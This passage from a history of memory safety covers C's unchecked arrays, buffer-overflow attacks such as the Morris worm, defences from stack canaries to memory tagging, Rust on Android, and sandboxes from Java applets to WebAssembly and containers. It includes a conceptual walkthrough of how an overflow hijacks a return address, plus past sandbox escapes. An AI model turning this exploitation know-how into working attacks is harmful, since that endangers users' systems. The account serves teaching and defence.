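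The compiler records an array's length where the programmer declares the array. But when the program passes the array to a function, the function receives only the address of the first element. It cannot check whether 10 or 10,000 elements follow unless the programmer passes the length separately.

Strings also lost their stored length. BCPL stored the number of characters at the start of each string, but B marked the end with a special character, as C does. Ritchie explains that the small space for the count had limited how long a string could be, and that keeping the count up to date had seemed less convenient than using an end marker. The count alone would not have prevented overflows, because it gives the length of the text and not the size of the space reserved for it.

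### How well people understood the danger

In October 1972, the year before Unix's developers rewrote its core in C, the US Air Force study *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described an attack much like a buffer overflow. An operating system function copied data between the system's memory and a user's without checking the addresses properly, so a user could write instructions over part of the system and "seize control of the machine". The attacker supplied a bad address instead of too much data, but in both cases the harm came from an unchecked write.

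Anderson's study also describes an attack that a bounds check blocked. The people planning a break-in to a Honeywell 635 could program it only in restricted versions of Fortran and BASIC, so they needed a way to run their own instructions. They considered using an out-of-bounds array index, but the Fortran system checked array accesses while a program ran. They then found a statement that would jump to any address held in an integer variable, and used it to run instructions they had placed in an array. This second method should have failed on Multics, because the processor would not run data as instructions.

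Little of this seems to have influenced everyday programming. Ritchie admitted in *On the Security of UNIX* (1977) that Unix "was not developed with security, in any realistic sense, in mind", and added that the same was true of most systems. Doug McIlroy, one of the Bell Labs researchers, wrote in *Bugs in V6 'dcheck'* (2014) that the idea of turning ordinary bugs into security holes "was not a commonplace back then", even among Unix's developers. Ritchie once fed an enormous line of input to most of the system's standard programs, and many crashed, which surprised nobody. The developers considered crashes tolerable if the input was outlandish. McIlroy, in *Buffer overflow found/fixed in v4 tape ;)* (2026), dated the change in attitude to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that spread across the internet partly by overflowing a buffer.

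Some people learned sooner. In the same discussion as McIlroy, Toomey (2026) quoted an October 1978 Unix newsletter about students who had access to the system's source code for about 30 minutes. They discovered that the login program did not properly check the length of a password, so they could get in by typing a password of a certain length followed by its encrypted form. The staff took two days to clean up.

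The security writer Adam Shostack argues in *Buffer Overflows and History*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that defences would have come earlier if people had discussed buffer overflow attacks more openly. One commenter replied that people had long known bounds checks as a way to catch bugs, but that a 1996 tutorial was the first to show clearly how easily an attacker could take over a program. The commenter also thought the tutorial had caused a large increase in attacks. Shostack and the commenter could both be right about the 1970s, because a warning in an Air Force report would have reached few of the people who were learning C.

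### A needless loss or a reasonable trade

C's designers arguably left out a protection that they could have included. Checked arrays appeared in the B5000 12 years before Ritchie finished the essentials of C, and in Hoare's compiler 10 years before, so their invention lag was −12 or −10 years. The Unix group had worked on Multics, and Elliott's customers had shown that people with small computers might gladly accept the overhead of the checks.

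But Multics is a poor guide to what was possible on a PDP-11. In 1973 its supervisor alone took up about 628 kilobytes, 26 times the memory of the Unix group's first PDP-11, and it depended on special hardware. Steve Johnson, who wrote lint, recalled in *Bugs in V6 'dcheck'* (2014) that checking array indexes was "often impractical" on slow machines with at most 64 kilobytes for a program and its data. In *extracting the lessons of Multics* (2004), Shapiro thinks Multics lost for economic reasons, not because people had bad taste. It arrived too late and cost too much, and the cheap microprocessors that followed could not yet support even basic protection.

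Hoare's compiler is a fairer comparison, since it ran on a computer with little memory. But Ritchie had a harder task because Unix's developers wanted to write the operating system in C, so the compiler's output had to be comparable in speed and size to hand-written assembly code. Among other languages of the period, the original Pascal allowed only fixed-size arrays, which programmers found confining, and Algol 68's flexible arrays needed a more complicated compiler.

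The hardware of 1973 was therefore a good reason not to check every array, but not a good reason to omit the check from su, which guarded the whole machine and needed only 70 more bytes of source code. Losh (2026), a programmer who joined McIlroy's discussion, remembers learning in an operating systems class to put low-overhead checks in the kernel, the core of the system, and let ordinary programs crash. That rule was about avoiding crashes, so it did not account for programs like su, where an error could give an attacker control.

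Scarce memory became a weaker excuse during the 1980s, as computers grew and C spread to nearly every kind of machine. By then the bigger problem was that C had discarded array lengths. If the language had kept them, compilers for small machines could have left out bounds checks and later compilers could have turned them on. Instead, a later compiler often had only an address to work with. Ritchie conceded in 1993 that C defined arrays so specifically that it was hard to add ways of treating them as complete objects.

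WG14, the committee that maintains the C standard, was slow to change its priorities. Its *C1X Charter*, for the revision that became the 2011 standard, still put "Trust the programmer" first among its principles, but added that support for safety and security should be demonstrable. A later version, *The C Standard charter*, still allows programmers to bypass safety checks when necessary, but says the need to do so should be minimised.

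## Protecting C programs afterwards, and replacing C

Even once computers had memory to spare, C compilers could not simply start checking every array, because a running program often had no record of an array's length. Engineers instead added protections to a system that was already in wide use and not designed for them. Most of these let an overflow happen but try to stop an attacker from exploiting it. More recently, some companies have begun writing new code in Rust, which can do the same work as C but rules out most memory errors.

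### How an overflow takes over a program

This C function asks for a name and prints a greeting:

```c
void greet(void)
{
    char name[16];
    gets(name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
}
```

The library routine `gets` copies a line of input into the array without checking that it fits. Suppose `name` occupies addresses 2000 to 2015, and the function's return address begins at 2016. An attacker sends a line whose first 16 bytes are machine instructions and whose next few bytes encode the number 2000. Those last bytes overwrite the return address. When `greet` ends, the computer jumps to address 2000 and runs the attacker's instructions with all the program's permissions.

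This attack works only if the program doesn't detect the damage before the function returns, the processor can run data as instructions, the attacker can predict the address 2000, and nothing checks whether 2000 is a valid place to return to. Canaries, non-executable memory, address randomization and control-flow integrity each remove one of these conditions, in that order. Memory tagging is designed to detect the overflow itself.

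### The worm of 1988 and the article of 1996

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself to thousands of computers on the internet. It spread partly through an overflow like the one above. *The Internet Worm* (Spafford, 1989) describes how the worm sent 536 bytes to fingerd, a program that answered questions about a computer's users and read its input with `gets`. The extra bytes changed the return address to point into the input. The attack worked only on VAX computers. On Sun computers fingerd crashed, because the worm had no version of the attack for them.

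*Sendmail Debug Mode*, an analysis from MIT, notes that `gets` existed for compatibility with older programs and should not have been needed after 1979. Spafford complained that experienced C programmers knew about such routines but kept using them, and he predicted that new flaws would appear as memories of the worm faded. The C standard dropped `gets` in 2011.

The worm also prompted some discussion of general defences. In a message that November, *Insecure hardware*, one programmer argued that hardware that separated code from data would have helped against the fingerd attack, though a similar attack might still have been possible. Multics had such hardware, but the computers the worm attacked did not use it.

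Eight years later, on 8 November 1996, the hacker magazine Phrack published "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", in which Elias Levy, writing as Aleph One, gave instructions for building these attacks. Crispin Cowan, who led the development of the first canary, recalls in the talk *StackGuard: A Historical Perspective* that people knew of buffer overflows before the article but had not widely exploited them, and that attacks became "rampant" afterward.

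### Canaries

Cowan's group announced StackGuard in December 1997, 13 months after the article. *StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) describes the tool, a small change to the GCC compiler. When a function starts, the compiled program puts a number between the function's arrays and its return address. This number is called a canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. An overflow that runs from an array to the return address overwrites the canary first, so the program checks the canary just before the function returns and stops if it has changed. The number is random, so an attacker cannot easily write the correct value back.

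The group collected published attacks on real programs and tried each one before and after recompiling the program with StackGuard. StackGuard stopped all of them, with no changes to the source code. In one case the flaw was in a shared library, and the attack kept working until the group recompiled the library too.

*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of attacks and defences, put the slowdown from a canary at less than 1% on average. But a canary detects only overflows that run across it. An attacker who can write directly to a chosen address can skip it, and one who can read the program's memory can copy it. Many programs also store the addresses of functions in ordinary variables, and an attacker can change those instead of the return address. People pointed out some of these gaps the day after StackGuard was announced. Cowan (1997) agreed on the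 Bugtraq mailing list that it protected only the return address, though it stopped most of the attacks the group had been able to obtain.

Microsoft added a canary option to its compiler in February 2002, according to the timeline in Meer (2010), *Memory Corruption Attacks*. It then recompiled the core of Windows with such protection for Windows XP Service Pack 2, a large free update released in August 2004. Cowan says Microsoft got canaries into mainstream use several years before the Linux community did, although the idea had started there.

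### Non-executable memory

With non-executable memory, as on Multics, the attacker's instructions may reach address 2000, but jumping there crashes the program.

In 1997 Alexander Peslyak, known as Solar Designer, released a patch that made the stack non-executable in Linux. Ordinary PC processors could not yet mark an individual page of memory as readable but not executable, so the patch used an older processor feature instead. PaX, another Linux patch, extended the protection to other data in 2000. In May 2003 the operating system OpenBSD introduced a rule that no page of memory could be both writable and executable, as van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues report in *Memory Errors*.

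Windows XP Service Pack 2 brought the idea to the mass market under the name Data Execution Prevention. By default, it covered only Windows' own system programs. Other applications were covered only if they opted in or the user changed a setting (Andersen and Abella, 2004, *Part 3: Memory Protection Technologies*). The full version also needed a suitable processor, and at the time Microsoft listed only two families, AMD's K8 and Intel's Itanium. In Microsoft's announcement (2004), an Intel executive promised wider support in PCs that autumn.

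Microsoft had reasons for caution. Some legitimate programs generate instructions while they run and then execute them, and the protection would make these programs crash. Microsoft also found that some computers failed to start in the processor mode that the protection required. US-CERT's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) urged people to install the update but warned that it might harm some programs.

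On a suitable processor the protection adds almost no overhead, but attackers can bypass it by using code already in memory instead of supplying their own. Solar Designer showed this in August 1997, only months after releasing the patch, by pointing a return address at a function in the standard C library. Later attackers refined the method by chaining many short pieces of existing code, a technique called return-oriented programming. Szekeres and colleagues note that a large library usually contains enough such pieces to carry out any computation.

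### Address randomization

An attacker who wants to reuse existing code has to know where it is in memory. In July 2001 PaX began placing parts of a program at different addresses each time it started, a technique called address space layout randomization (ASLR). If the operating system chooses among 2ⁿ equally likely positions, one guess succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, and a wrong guess will probably crash the program.

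How well this works depends on *n*. With 16 random bits there are 65,536 positions, so an attacker who can retry after each crash, with the layout unchanged, needs about 32,768 guesses on average, which a computer can make quickly. Researchers demonstrated such an attack in 2004 on 32-bit systems, whose addresses are too short for much randomness. Systems with 64-bit addresses can use far more positions, but on any system an attacker who can make the program reveal one address may be able to work out the rest.

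Randomization and non-executable memory depend on each other. Without randomization, an attacker can jump to a library function at a known address. Without non-executable memory, as Cowan explains, an attacker can put a long run of instructions that do nothing before the injected code, so a jump to any of them reaches that code. Microsoft included ASLR in Windows Vista in January 2007. In 2013 most Linux distributions still randomized only the libraries by default and left the main program at a fixed address, because making it movable slowed 32-bit programs by about 10%.

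### Control-flow integrity

Control-flow integrity, which Martín Abadi and colleagues proposed in 2005, checks the destination of a jump. Before the program runs, the compiler or another tool works out where each computed jump, call or return could legitimately go and marks those places. The running program checks for the right mark before it jumps. In the example above, address 2000 has no mark, so the program stops.

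The first version slowed programs by about 15% on average and 45% at worst. It was also hard to use with separately compiled libraries, because nobody can list all the legitimate destinations until all the parts are present. One solution is to let any indirect call reach any function that the program ever calls indirectly, but this gives attackers more functions to choose from. In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues listed the method as not deployed.

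Microsoft added a loose version of control-flow integrity, called Control Flow Guard, to Windows in 2014, for programs compiled to use it. In 2018 Apple added a related protection to the iPhone's processor, which cryptographically signs code addresses so that an attacker cannot easily forge one.

None of these defenses protects ordinary data. If a program keeps a variable called `isAdmin`, an attacker who overwrites it can gain administrator rights while the program still follows its normal paths through the code.

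### Memory tagging

Memory tagging is closer to a real bounds check. Each block of memory gets a small number, its tag, and each pointer to the block carries the same tag. The processor compares the two whenever the program uses the pointer. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so an overflow from one into the next causes a mismatch and the operating system can stop the program. When the program releases a block and reuses it, the block gets a new tag, so using an old pointer to it usually causes a mismatch too.

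Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, published its specification for tagging in 2019. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the original had weaknesses that ruled it out as a defence against attackers, and Apple worked with Arm on a stronger version, which Arm released in 2022. In one mode of the original, for example, the processor reported a mismatch only after a delay, during which an attack could continue. Researchers have also found ways to discover the tags on Google's Pixel phones by measuring how the processor behaved.

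In September 2025 Apple turned on the stronger version in all iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air, for the core of the operating system and more than 70 other processes. It has since added the protection to computers with M5 processors. Apple says the effect on performance is minimal, but it had to design the processor, the operating system and the memory allocator (the software that hands out blocks of memory) together, and to give up some chip area, speed and memory for tags. Its own attack team tried to rebuild old sets of exploits that had worked against iPhones, but could not get any of them past the new defence. This is encouraging because the team had every opportunity to know the system, though its members work for the company that makes it. Tagging still misses an overflow that stays within one block, and phones with older processors cannot use it.

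### How long each defence took

The table shows when each defence was first released publicly and when a mass-market product first had it on by default, even if only for part of the system. The last two columns give the time from the worm and from the Phrack article to that second date.

| Defence | First version | On by default | Years between them | Years from the worm | Years from the article |
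|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | December 1997 | Windows XP SP2, August 2004 | 7 | 16 | 8 |
| Non-executable memory on PCs | 1997 | Windows XP SP2, August 2004 | 7 | 16 | 8 |
| Address randomization | July 2001 | Windows Vista, January 2007 | 5½ | 18 | 10 |
| Control-flow integrity | 2005 | Windows, November 2014 | 9 | 26 | 18 |
| Memory tagging | 2019 (specification) | iPhone 17, September 2025 | 6 | 37 | 29 |

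Adoption was fairly quick by the standards of the software ideas that Redwine and Riddle studied, and most of the delay came before canaries were invented. The invention lag was about 25 years and the protection lag about 31, counting from 1973, when the essentials of C were in place. Counting from 1978, when the first widely available book on C came out, the lags were about 20 and 26 years.

The nine years between the worm and StackGuard are the hardest delay to excuse. According to Cowan, an intern wrote the prototype in a few days, in fewer than 100 lines. It required no knowledge that people lacked in 1988, when the worm had shown how an overflow changes a return address. However, few attackers seem to have used the technique before 1996, so fixing each flaw as it turned up may have looked good enough. Once attacks became common, a tool appeared within about a year. Someone could have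 avoided this delay, but it may be typical of how people respond to a danger that has struck only once.

The delay in adopting non-executable memory is easier to excuse, because common PC processors lacked proper support for it until shortly before 2004. This excuses the developers of Windows and Linux more than the chip designers, since Multics had shown decades earlier that processors could provide it.

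These defences made attacks harder but not rare. Van der Veen and colleagues examined about 15 years of public records, up to roughly 2012, and found that memory errors consistently made up almost 20% of them. They also found that memory errors were used in at least 63% of the attacks included in eight kits that criminals used to break into large numbers of computers. The kits still included attacks on flaws from as early as 2006, so part of the problem was that people had not installed updates.

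### Why stronger defences stayed in the laboratory

Researchers had proposed much stronger protections, and Szekeres and colleagues asked why almost nobody used them. They compared the slowdowns that developers had reported for their own tools, mostly on a standard set of demanding programs:

| Defence | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In general use in 2013? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes |
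| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Second copy of return addresses | 5% | 12% | No |
| Randomizing the main program too (32-bit) | 10% | 26% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | 16% | 45% | No |
| Bounds checks with padded blocks | 60% | 127% | No |
| Full memory safety for C | 116% | 300% | No |

They concluded from figures like these that a defence which slows programs by more than roughly 10% tends not to be widely adopted. Some people in the industry put the limit at 5%, and the rules of a Microsoft prize for new defences supported the lower number. The figures are rough because the developers had used different computers and sometimes different programs. The threshold also describes what companies had done, not what users would accept. Elliott's customers in the 1960s, for example, kept their bounds checks on when the company offered to remove them.

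Full bounds checking is slow in C because a pointer is only an address, so a checker has to find out which array the pointer belongs to and where that array ends. An early version of GCC with bounds checking, by Richard Jones and Paul Kelly, looked the array up in a separate data structure. Cowan reports that it slowed programs by a factor of 3 to 30. Later researchers reduced the average slowdown to about 60%, still six times the threshold, by padding each block of memory to a size that made its limits easy to calculate.

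Another solution is to store the limits inside each pointer, which makes the pointer larger. The program then cannot exchange data with libraries compiled in the old way, because the two lay out data differently in memory. Such incompatibility may have hindered adoption as much as slowness did. Keeping a second copy of return addresses slowed programs by only 5%, yet it was not in general use. PointGuard, a later project by Cowan's group, encrypted pointers in memory and ran fast, but the group abandoned it because it could not work reliably with existing libraries and the operating system. Companies also disliked any tool that required programmers to edit old source code or that sometimes stopped a correct program.

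The defences that spread were therefore the ones that required almost nothing of existing programs. C's designers had once kept its rules loose to accommodate a small amount of older code. By 2013 there were billions of lines of C and C++ (a later language based on C), and every new defence had to work with that code.

### How Rust prevents memory errors

Cowan ended the talk on StackGuard by saying that the attacks would continue until people adopted type-safe languages such as Java and Python. These languages check array bounds and usually have a garbage collector, which runs alongside the program and frees memory the program can no longer reach. That suits most applications, but a garbage collector takes time and memory at moments the programmer does not fully control, which makes it awkward to use in the core of an operating system.

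Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, does most of this work before the program runs. Each value has one owner, which is usually a variable, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner is no longer in scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through a reference, but no reference may outlast the value it refers to. The compiler enforces these rules and refuses to build a program that breaks them. It rejects this one:

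```rust
let a = vec![10, 20, 30];
let first = &a[0];
drop(a);
println!("{}", first);
```

The first line creates a list that belongs to `a`, and the second borrows its first number. The third line releases the list. The fourth would then read memory that the program might already have reused. A C compiler would generally accept the equivalent program, which might print 10, print nonsense or read something an attacker had put there. Rust's compiler reports an error at `drop(a)`, because the fourth line still uses `first`. Without that line, the program compiles.

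Rust also allows a value to have many readers or one writer at any time, but not both. Adding a number to a full list, for example, may move the list to a larger block of memory and leave existing references pointing at the old block. Rust therefore does not let a program add to a list while the program still holds a reference to one of the items.

Ownership does not prevent a program from asking for the eleventh item of a ten-item list, so Rust also keeps the list's length available and checks the index while the program runs, unless the compiler can prove the check unnecessary. Hoare's compiler made essentially the same check in 1963.

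Rust programmers can mark a block of code `unsafe` to do a few things that the compiler cannot verify, such as using raw memory addresses. They need this to control hardware or to call code written in C. Most of Rust's checks still apply inside the block, but the programmer must ensure that the unchecked operations are correct.

### Android's record

Szekeres and colleagues had called it unrealistic to rewrite everything in a safe language, because there was too much old code. Google's Android team mostly left the old code in place and wrote new code in Rust. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory errors made up more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025. After subtracting deletions, Google's developers added slightly more Rust than C and C++ to Android in the first three quarters of 2025.

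Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust by then, and the team had found one potential memory vulnerability in them, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ was about 1,000 per million. The Rust flaw was an overflow in CrabbyAVIF, which reads image files, and an attacker might have used it to run code on a phone. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 8.1 out of 10. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would also have blocked the attack, because the overflow would have run into one of the inaccessible pages it puts around large blocks of memory.

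The flaw was in unsafe code, which makes up about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. If unsafe Rust were as faulty per line as C, those lines should contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep thinks the difference is probably due partly to closer review of unsafe code and partly to enclosing it behind safe interfaces, which lets programmers check it without studying the rest of the program.

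The comparison has several weaknesses. The C and C++ figure comes from years in which many people searched the code, while much of the Rust is new and may contain undiscovered flaws. A rate based on a single flaw is also uncertain. Under the usual statistical method for rare events, one observed flaw is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines, even assuming the team has found every flaw. These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but it is so large that Rust's rate is probably still lower. Even if people had found only one in a hundred of the Rust flaws, the rate would be 20 per million, a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

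The fall to below 20% is harder to interpret, because a share partly depends on how many other vulnerabilities people find. Google also improved its other defences and its testing during those years. All the figures come from one company, which has experts in Rust and a strong interest in showing its decision was right.

Vander Stoep also reports that Google had to roll back medium-sized and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in code review and needed about 20% fewer revisions. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, but it did not assign the language at random, so teams may have chosen Rust for work that suited it. If the result holds elsewhere, it matters a good deal for adoption, because Rust would save developers work as well as improve security. A company that follows the 10%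 rule has to be persuaded to accept a slower program in exchange for security alone.

Old code remains a problem even on Android. BeyondMachines (2026) reports that Google's March 2026 update fixed a memory-corruption flaw that attackers were already using against selected targets. The flaw was in a display component from the chip company Qualcomm.

### Government pressure in 2025 and 2026

Governments have mostly relied on advice. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI updated a list of bad practices for software makers. The agencies called it dangerous to start a new product for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a suitable memory-safe language was available. They also asked makers of existing products to publish a plan by 1 January 2026 for dealing with memory errors, starting with the most exposed code, such as code that handles network traffic or encryption.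 In June 2025 CISA and the National Security Agency published a guide to adopting memory-safe languages, in which they recommended starting with new code, much as Android had done.

The list was voluntary, and a company that published no plan by the deadline broke no law.

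## Sandboxing: running untrusted code inside limits

Even with Rust, people will be running old C programs for decades, along with programs by strangers who may mean harm. A sandbox limits what such code can do. The code can perform any calculation, but it can reach files, the network or other programs only through trusted software that checks each request. For example, a photo viewer's sandbox might let it open only the picture the user chose. If an attacker took over the viewer with a malicious picture, they still couldn't read the user's tax return.

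### Software fault isolation

Computers usually keep programs apart by running them as separate processes, each with its own memory, and the operating system controls communication between them. This is slow when two pieces of code call each other constantly. *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) reports that sending one byte to another process and back took about 205 microseconds on a DEC workstation, while an ordinary function call took 0.1 microseconds. Many developers therefore ran add-ons inside the main program, where a faulty one could damage the rest of the program. Buyers of the page-layout program QuarkXPress blamed Quark when other companies' add-ons corrupted its data.

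Wahbe and colleagues kept both pieces of code in one process but altered the untrusted one so that it could write only to its own region of memory. Suppose the region starts at address 0x20000000 and positions within it take 24 bits. The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits, so the last six digits give the position and the first two identify the region. If an add-on tries to write to 0x12345678, which is outside its region, two extra instructions change the address first:

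```
address = address AND 0x00FFFFFF    gives 0x00345678
address = address OR  0x20000000    gives 0x20345678
```

The first instruction clears the two leading digits, and the second replaces them with the region's digits. The write lands at 0x20345678, inside the region. It may corrupt some of the add-on's data without an error message, but the main program is unharmed. An address already inside the region stays the same.

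A hostile add-on might jump past the two instructions and straight to the write. To guard against this, the compiler reserves a register (a storage slot in the processor) for the altered address, and the add-on's code never uses it. The register therefore always holds an address inside the region, even if the add-on skips the first instruction. Similar instructions confine jumps. Before the add-on runs, a separate program checks that all these instructions are in place, so the user doesn't have to trust whoever compiled it. The add-on also can't call the operating system directly to delete a file, and must instead go through trusted code that checks whether the request is safe.

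The extra instructions slowed a set of C programs by an average of 4.3% on both computers the group tested. The fastest calls into the sandbox took 1.1 microseconds on one computer and 0.75 on the other. However, this version let the add-on read any of the main program's memory. Confining reads as well raised the average slowdown to 21.8% on one computer and 17.6% on the other. Both figures are well above roughly 10%, the slowdown beyond which defences tend not to become widely used.

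Software fault isolation (SFI) was ready two years before web pages began to carry programs, and in *Omniware*, Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe proposed using it for those programs. But it worked only on RISC processors, which have simple, uniform instructions, and most home computers used Intel processors, whose instructions are more complicated. In *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*, McCamant and Morrisett adapted it to those processors in 2006.

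### Java applets

The first sandbox that millions of people used was the one for Java applets, small programs that a browser downloaded with a web page and ran automatically. Sun Microsystems released Java in mid-1995 as part of a browser called HotJava, and Netscape, whose browser led the market, soon adopted it. Sun's document *HotJava(tm)* called importing code across the network "an open invitation to security problems" and described several layers of defence. Java checked array bounds and did not let programs make up memory addresses. A component called the Security Manager, added soon after the first release, controlled what applets could access. Race (2025) recalls in *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* that an applet could not read the user's files without permission and could connect only to the computer it came from.

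Within months, researchers at Princeton found ways around these rules. *Java Security* (Dean, Felten and Wallach, 1996) describes one that abused the internet's directory of names, which translates a name such as example.com into one or more numerical addresses. When an applet asked to connect to a named computer, Netscape's browser looked up the addresses of that computer and of the applet's home server, and allowed the connection if the two lists shared an address. But attackers control the directory entries for their own names, so an attacker could list both the applet's home server and a machine inside the victim's company under one name. The lists then overlapped, and the applet could connect to the company's machine from behind its firewall. The group built an applet that did this, then broke into the machine through an old flaw in its mail program.

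Sun and Netscape fixed that flaw, but the group found a worse one just before submitting the paper. An applet could create its own class loader, the component that decides which piece of code a name refers to. The applet could then make two parts of a program treat the same data as different types, so that one part could change values the other had marked as private. This let an applet alter any variable in the system, including the Security Manager's own.

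Dean and colleagues blamed the design more than the individual mistakes. Sun had published neither a formal security policy nor a mathematical definition of what Java programs do, so nobody could prove that the sandbox worked. The Security Manager also checked a request only if the code in Java's library called it, so an applet got access whenever a programmer had forgotten to include the call. Dean and colleagues compared Java to the restricted Fortran in the 1972 Air Force study, whose makers had overlooked a single kind of jump.

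Attackers kept finding holes in Java's sandbox for years. Holzinger, Triller and colleagues, in *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation*, collected 87 published attacks on flaws from 2003 to 2013. Discarding duplicates and attacks they could not get to work left 61, which relied heavily on nine recurring weaknesses. Java's developers often fixed a particular hole without fixing the underlying cause, so attackers could use a similar hole instead. One attack on Java 7 still worked on a later version of Java 8 after minor changes.

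By 2013 Java was the software that criminals exploited most. Cisco (2014) reported that it accounted for 91% of the compromises that one of its security products recorded that year. Old software contributed, since 76% of the companies using Cisco's products still had Java 6, which no longer received public updates. Attacks on Java fell in 2014, which Cisco attributed partly to automatic updates, to prompts that asked users before Java ran, and to browsers that blocked old versions. Browser makers later stopped supporting applets, and Java's developers removed the last of the applet code from the version due in March 2026.

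The Security Manager did no better outside the browser. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal to retire it, explains that Java 1.0 had only eight library packages, so Java's programmers could manage the checks. As the library grew, it needed hundreds of checks and dozens of permissions. A developer who wanted only to restrict which files a program could read had to work out and grant every other permission the program needed. Few did, and the Security Manager was off by default for programs that people started themselves.

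### Splitting the browser in two

Browsers themselves went without a strong sandbox for much longer. Mosaic, released in 1993, ran as a single program with all the user's permissions, and most browsers still ran that way 15 years later. A memory error in the code that decoded pictures could therefore give an attacker access to every file the user could open.

Google released Chrome in September 2008 with a different design. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis) describes its two parts. The rendering engine reads web pages, runs their scripts and decodes images, all inside a sandbox. The browser kernel, outside the sandbox, stores passwords, uses the network and controls access to the user's files. The kernel downloads each website's small icon but sends it to the rendering engine for decoding and gets back plain pixels, so a flaw in the decoder gives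 an attacker control only of the engine.

To estimate how much this would help, Barth and colleagues took 129 flaws disclosed in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari over the previous year and worked out which part of Chrome each would have affected. Of the 54 that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (70%) would have been in the rendering engine, where the sandbox could contain them. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel. Eight of those came from failures to check requests to the operating system, so more sandboxing would not have helped.

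Chrome's own designers forecast the 70%, assuming that the sandbox has no holes and that all flaws are equally useful to attackers. Barth and colleagues acknowledged that counting flaws is an imperfect measure, but their method was reasonable because they used flaws in other companies' browsers that they had not chosen for the purpose.

Chrome's sandbox was weaker because the browser had to work with existing websites. Plug-ins such as Flash were designed to run with full access to the computer, so Chrome ran them outside the sandbox by default, and an attacker could use a plug-in to bypass it. The sandbox protected the user's files but did not separate one website from another. Someone who took over the rendering engine could still read every site's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in. Researchers had proposed browsers that separated sites more strictly, but these broke some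 existing pages. Google did not turn on separation between sites for most desktop users until 2018.

Memory errors remained dangerous despite the sandbox. TechSpot's *Google says 70 percent of serious security bugs are memory safety issues* reports on a Google review of 912 serious flaws in Chrome since 2015. Google's engineers said sandboxing had kept them only just ahead of attackers and was reaching its limits.

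By the measures in the first section, applets had a protection lag of about zero, because the sandbox was on by default from the start, while browsers had a lag of at least 15 years. But arriving early didn't guarantee that a sandbox worked well. Attackers repeatedly broke Java's, while Chrome's could contain most of the worst flaws from the day it appeared. Chrome's designers had an easier boundary to build, since it enforced a few broad rules between two processes that the operating system already kept apart. Java relied on checks scattered through a growing library, and one missing check could be enough to let an applet escape.

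### WebAssembly

WebAssembly also had a sandbox from the start, but its designers knew what had happened to Java. Engineers from Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple developed it as a compact format that lets browsers run programs, including those written in C, at close to full speed. *Bringing the Web up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Haas, Rossberg and colleagues, 2017) reviews earlier attempts to run such code on the web. Microsoft's ActiveX relied on digital signatures, which identify a program's publisher but don't confine the program. Google's Native Client sandboxed programs using masks much like those of Wahbe and colleagues, but it worked only in Chrome.

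A WebAssembly program gets one block of memory, and the browser stops the program if it tries to read or write past the end. The browser keeps its own data, the program's instructions and return addresses outside that block. If someone compiled the `greet` function from the previous section to WebAssembly, an attacker could still use a long name to overwrite other data in the block, such as the variable `isAdmin`, but could not reach the return address.

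Haas and colleagues also published a formal semantics for WebAssembly; Dean and colleagues had found that Java lacked one. It gives exact mathematical rules for what each instruction does and which programs a browser should accept. Haas and colleagues proved these rules sound, meaning an accepted program can never reach a state the rules do not cover. Such a proof rules out type confusion in the language, which the class loader attack on Java had exploited by making two parts of the system disagree about the type of a piece of data. It does not rule out mistakes in the software each browser uses to translate WebAssembly into machine instructions, so a program may still escape through such a mistake.

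The four companies made the main browsers, so they could make WebAssembly available almost everywhere at once. *Bringing the Web Up to Speed with WebAssembly* (Rossberg, Titzer and colleagues, 2018) reports that all major browsers supported it by December 2018.

### Containers

A container packages a program with the files it needs, so it runs the same way on any suitable computer. Docker, released in 2013, made containers popular with companies that run software on rented servers. Each container has its own view of files, processes and the network, but all the containers on a machine share the core of its operating system, usually Linux. This core keeps the containers separate, so an attacker who finds a suitable flaw in it can break out of one container and into the others. It accepts hundreds of kinds of request and is written mostly in C, both of which make flaws more likely.

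Two stronger sandboxes appeared in 2018. Google's gVisor puts a second, smaller kernel (the core of an operating system) between the container and Linux. This kernel is written in Go, a memory-safe language, and handles most of the container's requests itself. Amazon's Firecracker gives each container or small program its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a separate copy of the operating system. Cloud companies use such tools to run customers' code and, increasingly, code written by AI agents.

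Engineers already knew how to isolate programs properly during the five years between Docker and these tools. IBM had built virtual machines in the 1960s, and cloud companies were already using them to separate customers. But a virtual machine took much longer to start than a container and used far more memory. Firecracker cut the startup time to about an eighth of a second and the extra memory to about five megabytes. Engineers also had to keep existing Linux programs working, since that was much of Docker's appeal. Some programs run slowly under gVisor or make requests it does not support. Docker containers on Linux still share the operating system's core by default, so the stronger isolation does not yet provide general protection.

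### The iPhone and Windows

The table compares these platforms with two more, iPhone apps and Windows programs:

| Platform | Opened | Sandbox | Who controlled the platform | Old programs that had to keep working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java applets | 1995 | 1995 | Sun, with browser makers | None |
| iPhone apps | 2008 | 2008 | Apple | None |
| WebAssembly | 2017 | 2017 | Four browser makers together | None in the new format |
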